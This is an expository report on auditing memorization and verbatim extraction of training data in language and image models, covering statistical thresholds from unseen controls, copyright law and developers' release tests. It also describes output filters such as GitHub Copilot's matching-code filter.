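The total can't exceed the true near-verbatim probability, because the program counts only some of the near matches. It usually captures the important ones, because a probable continuation contains few tokens that aren't the model's top choice. Any such token has a probability of at most 50%, so a 50-token continuation with ten of them has a probability below 0.1%. A variant of the program drops a continuation as soon as it can no longer finish within five edits of the passage.

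The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs, or one 5,000th of that needed for 100,000 outputs. For one *Gatsby* passage with a near-verbatim probability of about 1%, it accounted for 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation as the search found no matches.

For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B had a 14% probability of producing the exact text, but at least a 72% probability of producing a version within five edits of it. Under the larger Llama 2 70B, 1,606 windows of the novel fell below the 0.1% threshold when only the exact wording counted, but passed it when versions within five edits counted too. Of those, 1,289 had an exact probability of zero, because under top-k sampling a single token outside the model's 40 most probable choices makes the exact text impossible. Many of the differences were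 trivial, such as a space after a dash. A scoring rule could ignore these by normalizing the finished texts, but normalizing can't fix an exact generation probability, because the model assigns probabilities to the spaces too.

A low result from the search does not show that a passage is safe, because the program may have dropped the continuation that would have led to that passage.

### Whether a model contains a copy

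Under US law, a model that contains a copy of a book could infringe copyright even if nobody extracts it. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. Lemley and Cooper argue that US courts will probably find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract.

In their view, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* because it produces the novel from the opening words every time, much as a computer produces a stored program. It doesn't contain *Sandman Slim*, which their methods could not extract. They tentatively conclude that if a model needs hundreds or thousands of attempts to produce a book, it doesn't contain that book in the legal sense either. If one output in 1,000 matches the book, the other 999 aren't stored in the model, and it seems odd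 to say that the matching one is. If every possible output counted as stored, a model would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They compare the model to Microsoft Word, which can produce any book but doesn't contain them all.

Lemley and Cooper also raise a good objection. The passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while every other output has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the passage clearly has a special status in the model. The comparison with Word is also weaker than it looks, because a typist has to supply all of *Hamlet* to produce it in Word, while someone who picks the right output from 1,000 supplies far less.

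The number of attempts needed to produce a passage also depends on the search method. Beam search often returns a passage with a generation probability of 0.1% on the first attempt, because that can still be the most probable 50-token continuation. Lemley and Cooper accept this, so they treat only the works that beam search fails to extract as doubtful cases, and better search methods would reduce their number. Anyone who downloads Llama can use beam search, whereas users of a commercial chatbot generally have to use the developer's settings.

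Their article discusses several people who would put the line elsewhere:

- The U.S. Copyright Office has said that model weights are fixed, so anything contained in them is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.
- Cooper's earlier article with Grimmelmann asks only for a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, which 1 in 1,000 easily is. Lemley and Cooper reply that this proves memorization without proving that a copy persists in the model.
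- *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that getting a work out of a model doesn't by itself establish that the model holds a copy. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper answer that a separate system draws the picture in that case, while a language model generates the text itself.
- The legal scholar Oren Bracha makes a similar argument. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with it as policy but doubt that it describes US law, since courts have not required a copy to communicate anything to anyone.

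European courts have also split on whether a model contains copies of its training data. The Munich court in the GEMA case held that OpenAI's models contained copies of lyrics they had memorized, a ruling now under appeal. An English court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) that an image generator was not an infringing copy of its training images. No US court has decided the question, and a copy in a model could still be fair use or too trivial to matter. The article discloses that Lemley has represented AI developers in copyright suits, including Meta and Anthropic.

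### What an auditor has to report

Cooper's criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows that a single coverage percentage can hide how rarely a model produces each phrase. The study generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, or about 100 times as much text as each book contains. If a short phrase has a 2% chance of appearing in one output, it has an 87% chance of appearing in at least one of 100, so pooling matches across outputs can produce near-total coverage from phrases that rarely appear in any one output.

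Cooper also reports that the study's code prompted GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, but that he found no such instruction for the other two models. He estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, and he objects that the paper suggests the outputs could replace the books but doesn't say what they cost to generate.

An auditor's report should therefore include:

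- the prompts, with their length, any hidden instructions and how much of their text came from the work itself;
- the number of attempts per prompt, including the failures, and their cost if the report makes claims about what ordinary users could do;
- the model version and sampling settings, such as greedy decoding, top-k sampling or beam search, and the temperature, which controls how random the choices are;
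- how the auditor selected the outputs, in particular whether the score describes a typical output, the best one or all of them pooled.

For example, an auditor might write that a model, given a 50-token prompt from the book and using top-k sampling with k set to 40, produced the next 50 tokens exactly in 3 of 1,000 outputs. A reader can calculate that the generation probability is probably between 0.06% and 0.9%. If the auditor writes only that the model reproduced the passage, the reader can't tell this model from one that does it every time.

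## Setting the threshold with text the model never saw

Suppose an auditor finds that a model has a 0.3% chance of producing a particular 50-token passage from its prompt. To tell whether this is evidence of memorization, the auditor needs to compare it with the model's chances of producing similar passages that were not in its training data. If those chances are often 0.3% too, the finding is not evidence of memorization. If the highest chance among thousands of such passages is 0.001%, the model has almost certainly memorized the original passage.

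Musicologists search prior art for innocent explanations of a similarity. An auditor can measure how often similarity arises innocently by running the same test on matched controls, such as text that people wrote after the model's training ended. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues worked out how to turn the controls' scores into a threshold with a known false positive rate.

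### Ranking a passage among the controls

1. The auditor chooses candidates and controls by the same rule, so that they share a source, format and length and differ only in whether the model trained on them. With Wikipedia, the candidates can be entries from before the training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, and the controls can be entries from after it.
2. Before seeing any scores, the auditor fixes the model, sampling settings, prompts, scoring rule and acceptable false positive rate.
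3. The auditor scores every control and ranks the scores from highest to lowest.
4. The acceptable false positive rate determines which place in the ranking supplies the threshold.
5. The auditor scores the candidates in exactly the same way and flags those that score above the threshold. A tie doesn't count.

Statisticians call this a conformal test. Each candidate gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

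N is the number of controls, and the 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is the acceptable false positive rate times (N + 1), rounded down.

With 199 controls, N + 1 is 200. At a 5% false positive rate, K is 10, so the threshold is the 10th-highest control score. If three controls match or beat a candidate, its p-value is 4/200, or 0.02, and the auditor can flag it at 5%. At 1%, K is 2, and the auditor can't flag the same candidate. At 0.4%, 200 × 0.004 is 0.8, which rounds down to zero, so there is no threshold and the auditor can't flag any candidate, however high its score. The lowest rate 199 controls can support is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. An auditor who wants 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

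If a candidate is really unseen text that ended up on the wrong list, the auditor chose it the same way as the controls, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top 10 is 10/200, which is the promised 5%. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, which is useful because the distributions are strange. In one of Cooper and colleagues' experiments, 90% of the controls scored exactly zero.

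The 5% is an average over the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. With 199 controls, the true rate for a given threshold will usually be between 2.4% and 8.4%. With 5,000 controls and a 0.1% target, Cooper and colleagues put the range at 0.03% to 0.2%.

### When the prompt supplies the words

Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token passages from Wikipedia entries word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and on 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen. Anyone who tested only the training passages could have reported a 70% extraction rate. A threshold set high enough to exclude the unseen passages would exclude all the training passages too.

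Researchers previously banned prompts that openly give away the answer. Controls, which are texts the model never saw, make the ban unnecessary and also help catch prompts that give away the answer less openly. In one published method, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly modified version on Llama 2 13B. A 14-token string made the model produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing 100% of the shots you don't take. But a 22-token string also made it produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model was trained. That string contained several of Brunson's words, including "worst" and "possible scenario".

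Llama may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't prove it. The method's inventors ran their own controls, none of which passed. However, those controls were random strings and news sentences rather than quotations, and the inventors tested them on different models from the ones they used for their main results.

Controls would also help settle the dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which put a summary of each excerpt in the prompt. The study could have run the same test on novels published after the models were trained. Any coverage of those novels would have come from stock phrases and words in the summaries, so only coverage above that level would be evidence of memorization.

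### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when OLMo 2's training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave OLMo 2 32B 50 tokens of each entry and checked whether its greedy output matched the text that followed.

| Tokens that must match | Training passages reproduced | False positive floor, from controls |
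|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 58% |
| 10 | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Raising the threshold from 10 tokens to 50 cuts the floor, the rate at which the model reproduces control passages, from about a quarter of the rate for training passages to about a twentieth. Even the lower figure is an overestimate, because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff.

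Greedy output either matches or doesn't, so it allows only one threshold. Generation probabilities let the auditor choose a false positive rate and calculate the threshold from it. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold was a probability of 95% for 10-token passages and about 1 in 112,000 for 50-token passages. A short passage therefore counts only if the model is almost certain to generate it, while a long passage can count even if the model would almost never generate it.

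Cooper and colleagues then subtracted the 0.1% of passages that would pass by chance. That left 2.64% of the 50-token passages as memorized, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones. The 50-token test found more memorization although it produced far fewer matches. These figures are estimates for the whole group and don't identify which flagged passages passed by chance.

The study of 200 books followed a common convention and counted a 50-token window as extracted only if its probability was at least 0.1%, about 110 times the 1 in 112,000 threshold from these controls. That convention produces few false positives but misses a good deal of memorized text.

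### Controls that were in the training data

Text with a recent date may still contain older passages. An encyclopedia entry from 2024 may reuse a paragraph from 2015, and a new novel may quote an old poem. Such text is a contaminated control, because the model may have memorized the older passage.

Cooper and colleagues found 12 contaminated passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, ten of them near the top of the ranking. At the strictest false positive rate the controls could support, 0.02%, the threshold is the highest control score, so one contaminated passage can set it. Removing the 12 raised the share of 50-token passages that counted as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%.

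Contamination makes an auditor too cautious, since it can only raise the threshold. Removing suspicious controls carries the opposite risk. These controls have high scores, so if an auditor removes a few that were really new text, the threshold will be too low. For books, Cooper and colleagues used an AI model to look for earlier sources of high-scoring passages, and removed a passage only after a person had confirmed the source. This rule is sensible, but an auditor should also publish the results with and without the removals.

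With very short passages, the idea of a clean control breaks down, because almost any two-token sequence already appears somewhere in the training data.

### Using one book to calibrate another

The share of Wikipedia a model has memorized doesn't show how much of a particular novel it has memorized. To set a threshold for single books, Cooper and colleagues scored every overlapping 50-token window of a book that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, then did the same for a book by the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

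Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeats lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and from *The Hunger Games*, and the model had been trained on both, so these quotations had to be removed first.

| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share of book memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown, *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* (2025) | 10^−21 | 68.5% |
| Suzanne Collins, *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) | 10^−27 | 53.3% |
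| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* (2024) | 10^−24 | 31.3% |
| Joseph Finder, *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* (2025) | 10^−24 | Almost none |

The thresholds average about 38% per token over 50 tokens for Brown and 29% for Collins. Llama never exceeded them on new prose by either author, so predicting a passage modestly better than that for 50 tokens is enough to show that the model has seen it before. The Finder result is reassuring because Llama also trained on *Killer Instinct*, yet only one window of the book passed, so the method isn't simply flagging old books or familiar authors.

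These thresholds don't come with a false positive rate. Neighboring windows share most of their text, so tens of thousands of windows from one book amount to far fewer independent controls. A different control book might contain a more predictable paragraph and give a higher threshold. Cooper and colleagues tested how much this could matter by multiplying each threshold by 100,000. The shares fell to 55.6% for Brown, 46.4% for Collins and 28.4% for Coates, so most of the result would hold even if the thresholds were much too low.

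The thresholds also depend on the model, so an auditor can't reuse one model's threshold for another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold from Coates's control book was 10^−36, a trillion times lower than for the 70B model.

### Memorized text that nobody will see

A passage that barely passes Brown's threshold is so unlikely to be generated that nobody could make enough attempts to see it. It makes no sense to call such a passage "extractable", even if there is good evidence that the model memorized it.

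Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it meets two conditions. Its score must exceed the threshold set by matched controls, and a fixed procedure must be able to produce it within a stated number of attempts with a stated probability, such as 95%. A passage can meet either condition without the other. For example, a 10-token phrase that the model generates on 50% of attempts will probably appear within the first few, but 50% is below the 95% control threshold for passages of that length.

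With up to 100,000 attempts per window, someone can extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% counting versions within five edits. Within that limit, someone who needs the exact wording can't get about four-fifths of what Llama memorized from the book.

The 100,000 attempts are only an illustration, and a better search method can recover more text with less compute. Using about as much compute as 20 attempts, the beam search from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* recovered 17.1% of the novel within five edits, including 2.3% that ordinary sampling would probably not produce in 100,000 attempts. The new definition allows for this by counting any procedure that uses comparable compute, so a claim about extractable memorization is incomplete unless it names the procedure and the compute allowed.

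### Testing many passages at once

A conformal test limits the false positive rate for each candidate separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false flags.

The strictest remedy limits the chance of making even one false claim. The auditor divides the acceptable chance by the number of candidates and uses the result as the false positive rate for each. Holding the chance at 5% across 5,000 candidates means testing each at 0.001%, which takes about 100,000 controls.

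Most auditors will find it more practical to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the J candidates by p-value, lowest first, and compares the p-value in place r with r × q / J, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. They then find the last candidate whose p-value is no higher than its limit, and flag it and every candidate before it.

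Suppose an auditor tests 10 candidates against 199 controls, with q at 5%. The limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. If the six lowest p-values are 0.005, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the fourth is exactly at its limit and the later ones are above theirs, so the auditor flags four candidates. A plain 5% test would flag all six.

### The wrong baseline for images

In statistics, the null is the distribution of scores when no memorization has occurred. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) argue in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that most audits of image generators go wrong in establishing it. They tested claims about a whole model and claims about single images.

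The test for a whole model compares the model's outputs with its training images and with an equal number of held-out images that it did not train on. It counts the outputs that nearly duplicate a training image and subtracts the number that nearly duplicate a held-out one. It then mixes the two sets of real images, relabels them at random as "training" and "held-out", and recalculates the difference. It repeats the relabeling 199 times and calculates the p-value with the same formula as the conformal test. The test is exact if the held-out images are a random part of the original pool, because a model that has memorized nothing is no more likely to duplicate images from the half it trained on.

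They tried several scores on 29 small generators, for which they could check every output against the training data. Four generators copied heavily, 24 copied essentially nothing, and they set aside one borderline case. Every score flagged the four that copied heavily. An older test, read in the usual way, also flagged 10 of the 24 that copied essentially nothing. A score based on whether each output's closest real image was a training image flagged 7 of the 24, even with relabeling. The near-duplicate count flagged none of the 24.

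Those seven flags weren't statistical errors, since a model's outputs can be slightly more similar to its training images without copying any of them. A correct baseline shows only that a score is higher than it would be by chance, so the score itself still has to measure reproduction.

For single images, Majhi and Bagchi used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a popular image generator, and 61 images that other researchers had confirmed it memorized. For each one, they generated several pictures from captions known to trigger it and took the median similarity between those pictures and the original.

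The pictures generated from a caption should be scored against that caption's image, and the score compared with those of other captions whose images the model has not memorized, each scored against its own image. Comparing the pictures with random images is misleading because a caption that describes a red barn produces pictures of red barns, which resemble the barn photo more than they resemble a random photo, whether or not the model memorized it. When Majhi and Bagchi used random images as the baseline for 2,365 control images that the model had not memorized, 596 of them were classified as memorized. Text has the same problem, since a story generated from a summary of a novel will resemble that novel more than it resembles a random one.

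With 300 control captions and a false discovery rate of 5%, the audit confirmed 36 of the 61 images. As a check for false alarms, 61 of the controls were treated as candidates in each of 20,000 random trials, and the audit flagged at least one of them in only 0.01% of trials. With only 61 control captions, the audit confirmed 32 images. The lowest possible p-value was 1/62, so the procedure could not flag any image unless it flagged at least 20. An audit likely to find only a few memorized items therefore needs many controls.

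The usual fixed rule flags an image if any output has a similarity above 0.5. It flagged 39 images, 30 of which the audit had also confirmed, which is not bad for an uncalibrated threshold. The results differed much more for methods that reduce memorization. After one such method, the fixed rule still flagged 21 images and the audit confirmed none.

Majhi and Bagchi attribute this to using a proper null, but much of it comes from the choice of score. The rule uses the most similar output, while the audit uses the median, which can miss a copy that appears in one output out of ten. When they calibrated the maximum against controls in the same way, they confirmed about 46 of the original 61 images. A developer who wants to know whether copies can still appear should use the calibrated maximum.

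The audit can also miss copying if it compares outputs with the wrong original. Stable Diffusion 2 has memorized a room that appears in many product photos with different floors. When Majhi and Bagchi compared each prompt's outputs with only the photo its caption came from, they confirmed no matches, but 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs closely matched some photo in the collection. A text auditor would make the same mistake by comparing a generated license clause with only one of the many documents that contain it.

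### Models that complete text they never saw

Matched comparisons depend on a model being unable to memorize text it hasn't seen. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) seem to challenge the link between reproducing a text and having trained on it. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch.

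The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, but in this version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues had deleted only exact copies. They randomly chose some of the sequences that the models still completed and found near-duplicates of every one in the remaining data. One was the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted. The 40% figure is therefore not strong evidence against using reproduction to prove training. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new models completed only about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

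Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training passage should count as a training passage, since the model has seen its content. Under their definition, a valid control can't have any close variant in the training data. Liu and colleagues' own search supports this reply, because they found no case in which a model invented a distinctive passage without a source. Matched controls can also deal with the Roman numerals if they include similar lists.

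Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately train a model to reproduce a text without using an exact copy. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, and trained existing models on the altered versions only. Some versions had about half their tokens replaced with random ones, and others had letters randomly switched between upper and lower case. Many of the models could then complete the original almost perfectly. Searching the training data for exact runs of tokens would not reveal the original, so such a search can't establish that a control is clean.

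If near-duplicates count as matches, a match no longer identifies its source. A model that completes a paragraph of a novel may have learned it from the book, a review or a fan site. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a similar problem with membership tests, which use a model's behavior to guess whether it trained on a given item. The tests often flagged unseen items that closely resembled a training item. They imagine an auditor using such a test in court, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it fails on these lookalikes. It is still valuable for a novelist to learn that a model has memorized their paragraph from somewhere, but this doesn't prove that the developer downloaded the book.

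### Proof that a model trained on a particular work

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that controls measure the wrong false positive rate. Controls measure how often the test flags other texts under the one model that exists. They say the relevant rate is how often the test would accuse a developer who had trained the same model without the work. Measuring that would require retraining the model many times, which outsiders can't do.

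In their extreme example, half of all models trained without a certain text happen to predict it very well, while no model predicts any of the controls well. The false positive rate estimated from the controls would be zero, but the true rate for that text would be 50%.

They also doubt that text from after a cutoff is ever comparable to the training data. It mentions new dates, people and events, so a test may detect a text's age instead of whether the model trained on it. An author's unpublished drafts are no better as controls, because once the finished work is out, other people quote and discuss it, and the model may have trained on what they wrote.

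They propose that the owner add something random to the text before publishing. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then later check how the model ranks the true number among all billion possibilities. If the model did not train on the article, the true number is no more likely to rank first than any other, so the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a billion. The test requires no retraining and no judgment about what is comparable. However, it works only if the model has learned the number, and it can't be used for works already published without one, such as a novel from 2003.

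Cooper and colleagues' test is also a ranking, so the disagreement is mostly about where the alternatives come from. The news site uses other numbers that it could equally well have chosen, while Cooper and colleagues use texts that an auditor considers similar. When passages are drawn at random from Wikipedia, the error rate estimated from the controls includes the accidents that Zhang and colleagues describe. That error rate doesn't apply to a passage that someone brings to court because the model reproduces it, since the passage wasn't drawn at random. A songwriter who picks the disputed phrase after hearing both songs creates the same problem.

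The two teams agree about long reproductions. Zhang and colleagues accept them as sound proof of training, assuming that a model would have a negligible chance of producing the text without training on it. Controls can show how small that chance is for comparable text. The objection matters most for short passages and scores just above the threshold, and much less for the half of *The Da Vinci Code* that scores at least 100,000 times higher than anything in the control book.

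### When no good control exists

The 2024 Wikipedia entries will never match the pre-cutoff ones perfectly. If they cover newer and less familiar subjects, the model will predict them less well, and the threshold will be too low. If they follow a more standardized format, the model will predict them better, and the threshold will be too high. Using other pre-cutoff entries for the comparison would not help, since the model may have memorized those too.

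Some works have no possible control. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, and models have almost certainly trained on all of them. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader baseline, such as other mysteries that the model hasn't seen, and saying so in the results. An auditor could make this safer by scoring several kinds of unseen prose and using the highest threshold. Cooper and colleagues did something similar when they applied *The Da Vinci Code*'s threshold, the highest of the four, to every book. But people have imitated Doyle for more than a century, so a model may predict his style unusually well without remembering a particular page, and a baseline of modern mysteries would not reveal that.

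A control also stops being valid once a model has trained on it. A novel from 2025 is a valid control for Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in 2023, but the next model may train on it. An auditor comparing successive models has to find new controls each time, and some of the difference between the results will come from the change in controls.

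## Thresholds in release reports, output filters and regulation

Few thresholds in everyday use come from matched controls. Model developers mostly follow a research convention, GitHub chose a length to suit its coding tool, and officials in Europe and the United States have not set a number.

### What developers test before a release

Cooper and colleagues describe the 50-token extraction test as standard in the reports that developers publish with new models. For example, Google's report on Gemma 3, a family of models with downloadable weights, describes a test that sampled training data evenly across its sources, gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and compared its next 50 with the original. Google counts text as exactly memorized if all 50 tokens match, and as approximately memorized if the output is within an edit distance of 10%, which allows five edits.

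The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives no sample size and shows the rates only in a chart with a logarithmic scale. It reports that the approximate rate was roughly 24 times the exact rate on average. The three larger versions of Gemma 3 differed only marginally, so the choice of rule affects the rate far more than the choice of model.

That ratio has varied a lot. *Gemma* (2024) sampled 10,000 documents from each corpus, and the looser rule caught roughly 50% more text than the exact one. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the increase was much smaller, and for some data sources there was none. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) applied the same rule to more than 700,000 training documents. It reports a trend toward approximate memorization, which it calls less severe. But as exact copying becomes rarer, a growing share of the near matches may be text that any good model could almost predict.

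Control passages that a model was not trained on could help separate memorization from matches that would occur anyway, but neither the Gemma 3 nor the Gemini 2.5 report describes any. In the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, the match rate on controls was at most 0.04% for 50 exact tokens. A control rate of 0.04% hardly matters if a model reproduces 1% of its training passages, but it could account for the whole result if the model reproduces 0.01%. To show that the control rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 controls with no matches, far fewer than the 700,000 training documents. The control rate for near matches must be at least as high as the rate for exact matches, because every exact match also passes the looser rule.

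Google's small model VaultGemma works a little like a control. Google trained it on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, but with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one stretch of text can affect the model. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no exact or approximate matches in roughly a million samples, so a model that can barely memorize anything probably produces chance matches in fewer than 3 passages per million. However, VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2 on standard benchmarks, and a stronger model would predict more passages correctly without having memorized them.

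The newer *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contains no memorization test. It mentions only that the developers filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation, so readers cannot check whether the filtering worked.

Other developers score similarity without a cut-off. For *Apertus* (2025), an open model family, the developers inserted book passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library, into the training data up to 128 times. To limit memorization, they trained the models to skip some tokens in each passage. They then prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens and scored the next 500 with Rouge-L, a longest-common-subsequence measure. The average was about 0.18, the same as for unrelated Gutenberg texts. This is good evidence that the method works on average, but an average could hide rare copies. If the models had reproduced one passage in 100 perfectly, it would have risen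 only to about 0.19.

*TildeOpen LLM* reports a test that prompted the model with half of each of 965 training documents. The continuations had low average similarity to the originals, but the highest-scoring ones were very close. The developers had to read the flagged documents to learn why, and found that in some cases the model had seen the text repeatedly during training.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of European Portuguese web pages and AMALIA, a model made by training EuroLLM further on that collection. AMALIA's developers prompted it with the first half of each sampled document, up to about 2,000 tokens, and counted the consecutive words it got right. More than 99% of samples scored six or fewer. Because one wrong word ends a run, a near-verbatim copy could also score six. The comparison with EuroLLM is more informative. The two models scored similarly, so the extra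 training probably added little memorization, though EuroLLM may already have memorized some of the same pages.

### What a published rate leaves out

A memorization rate also depends on the prompt's format. Chat products wrap each message in a template, a set of markers that shows whose turn it is. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that adding the template substantially lowered measured memorization for every model and prompt length tested, because the model then has to begin a reply instead of continuing the passage. Testing with the template may therefore miss text the model has memorized, and rates measured without it may overstate how much of that text reaches chat users.

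Google's developers partly addressed this for Gemini 2.5 by sending it 3,750 prompts that repeated a single token many times, to try to push it out of its usual chat behavior. The model diverged about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of the text it then produced matched training data, often boilerplate code or web content.

The number of attempts also affects the measured rate, but sometimes less than one might expect. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the open model Comma reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 2.15% of its outputs. Counting a prompt as successful if any of its ten outputs matched gave 3.1%. The figure rose by less than half because prompts with at least one match matched in about seven of their ten outputs on average.

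Low averages then appear in policy arguments. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 reports for reproduction rates of about 1–4%. Stout correctly adds that these rates don't measure the share of the training set that a model has memorized. But he also gives a rate of about 0.1% for GPT-2, based on the 604 extractions that Carlini's team confirmed among more than 600,000 outputs. The team checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so this calculation treats all the others as free of memorized text.

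Even a correct average would be a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorized, since a model with a low overall rate, such as Llama 3.1 70B, can have memorized nearly all of *1984*. A release test can reasonably show whether a developer's new model memorizes less than its last one, but finding out how much of one novel it has memorized requires testing that novel.

### How GitHub's filter works

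GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, has one of the better-documented output filters. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), GitHub let developers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace, in June 2022.

GitHub (2023) later explained that the check compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public code on GitHub.com. Depending on the developer's settings, it either blocks a match or shows it with a list of the repositories that contain it.

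These two descriptions define slightly different thresholds. A 60-character suggestion can never trigger the filter under the first, but it might under the second if the programmer has already typed the 90 characters that come before it in some public file. An auditor looking for memorization would leave out the typed characters because they came from the prompt. Including them makes sense for a filter, because the finished program will contain the copied passage whoever typed the first part.

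In English prose, 150 characters is about 27 words, fewer than the 37 or so that researchers require before they claim memorization. Code is also more predictable than prose, so many matches of this length may be coincidences. GitHub doesn't need to rule these out, because it describes the filter as a guard against matches even when the model produces them by coincidence.

The filter must search its index while the programmer waits, which favors exact matching. A common type of index lists every position in the collection, sorted by the text that follows, so that a program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool, reports times for both kinds of search on a collection of 8.6 billion tokens. With nothing preloaded into memory, 95% of exact searches finished within 0.9 milliseconds, while 95% of searches that also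 accepted similar wording finished within 253 milliseconds. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, with very loose settings, the median search took 0.13 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 5.7 seconds. An uncompressed index for that collection would need 56 terabytes, including the text itself.

Exact-match filters miss altered copies, so a filter that finds nothing has not shown that the output is original.

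### What each error costs

According to GitHub's documentation, *Code referencing*, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. A programmer who blocks them therefore loses at most about one suggestion in 100, and can usually write the missing code or ask for another version. A missed match may do more harm, because code under a restrictive license could end up in a commercial product unnoticed.

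A short threshold makes sense because a missed match does much more harm than a false alarm. Displaying matches instead of blocking them reduces the harm of a false alarm further, since the programmer can look at the source and decide. GitHub added the display partly because some programmers want to credit the original code or use it as a proper dependency. But a list of matches takes work to interpret. In GitHub's (2021) early study of how often Copilot repeats its training data, an automatic filter flagged 473 cases. The researcher sorted them into categories, warned that some were borderline and released the data so that others could disagree.

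GitHub will take legal responsibility for a suggestion challenged as infringing only if the customer has set the filter to block matches, according to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*. The 150-character threshold therefore also helps determine who bears the legal risk, which a memorization test does not do.

The same length would be a poor choice for song lyrics. The 15-word passage in the GEMA case is well under 150 characters, yet the Munich court held that ChatGPT infringed copyright by reproducing it. Anthropic has a rule with no minimum length. The programmer Simon Willison compared the system prompts of two Claude models, the standing instructions each receives before a conversation. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a new section prohibiting the model from reproducing song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles,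 in whole or in part. The model has to apply this rule itself, without an index to check against. Taken literally, the rule covers a chorus that a length filter would miss, but also a single line that a student wants to quote in an essay.

### What the EU and the US Copyright Office ask for

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 1.4 of its copyright chapter, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, alert users that such uses are prohibited. The measure doesn't specify a number of words or tokens or require a test.

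The third draft of the EU GPAI Code came closer than the final version to regulating memorization itself. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* quotes a commitment to make reasonable efforts to keep a model from memorizing content "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". The word "repeatedly" implied a rate, but the draft did not specify one. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version dropped the measure aimed at the model. A developer can now try to meet the commitment with an output filter, even if the model has memorized a great deal. This is harder when the weights are downloadable, because other people can run the model without the filter.

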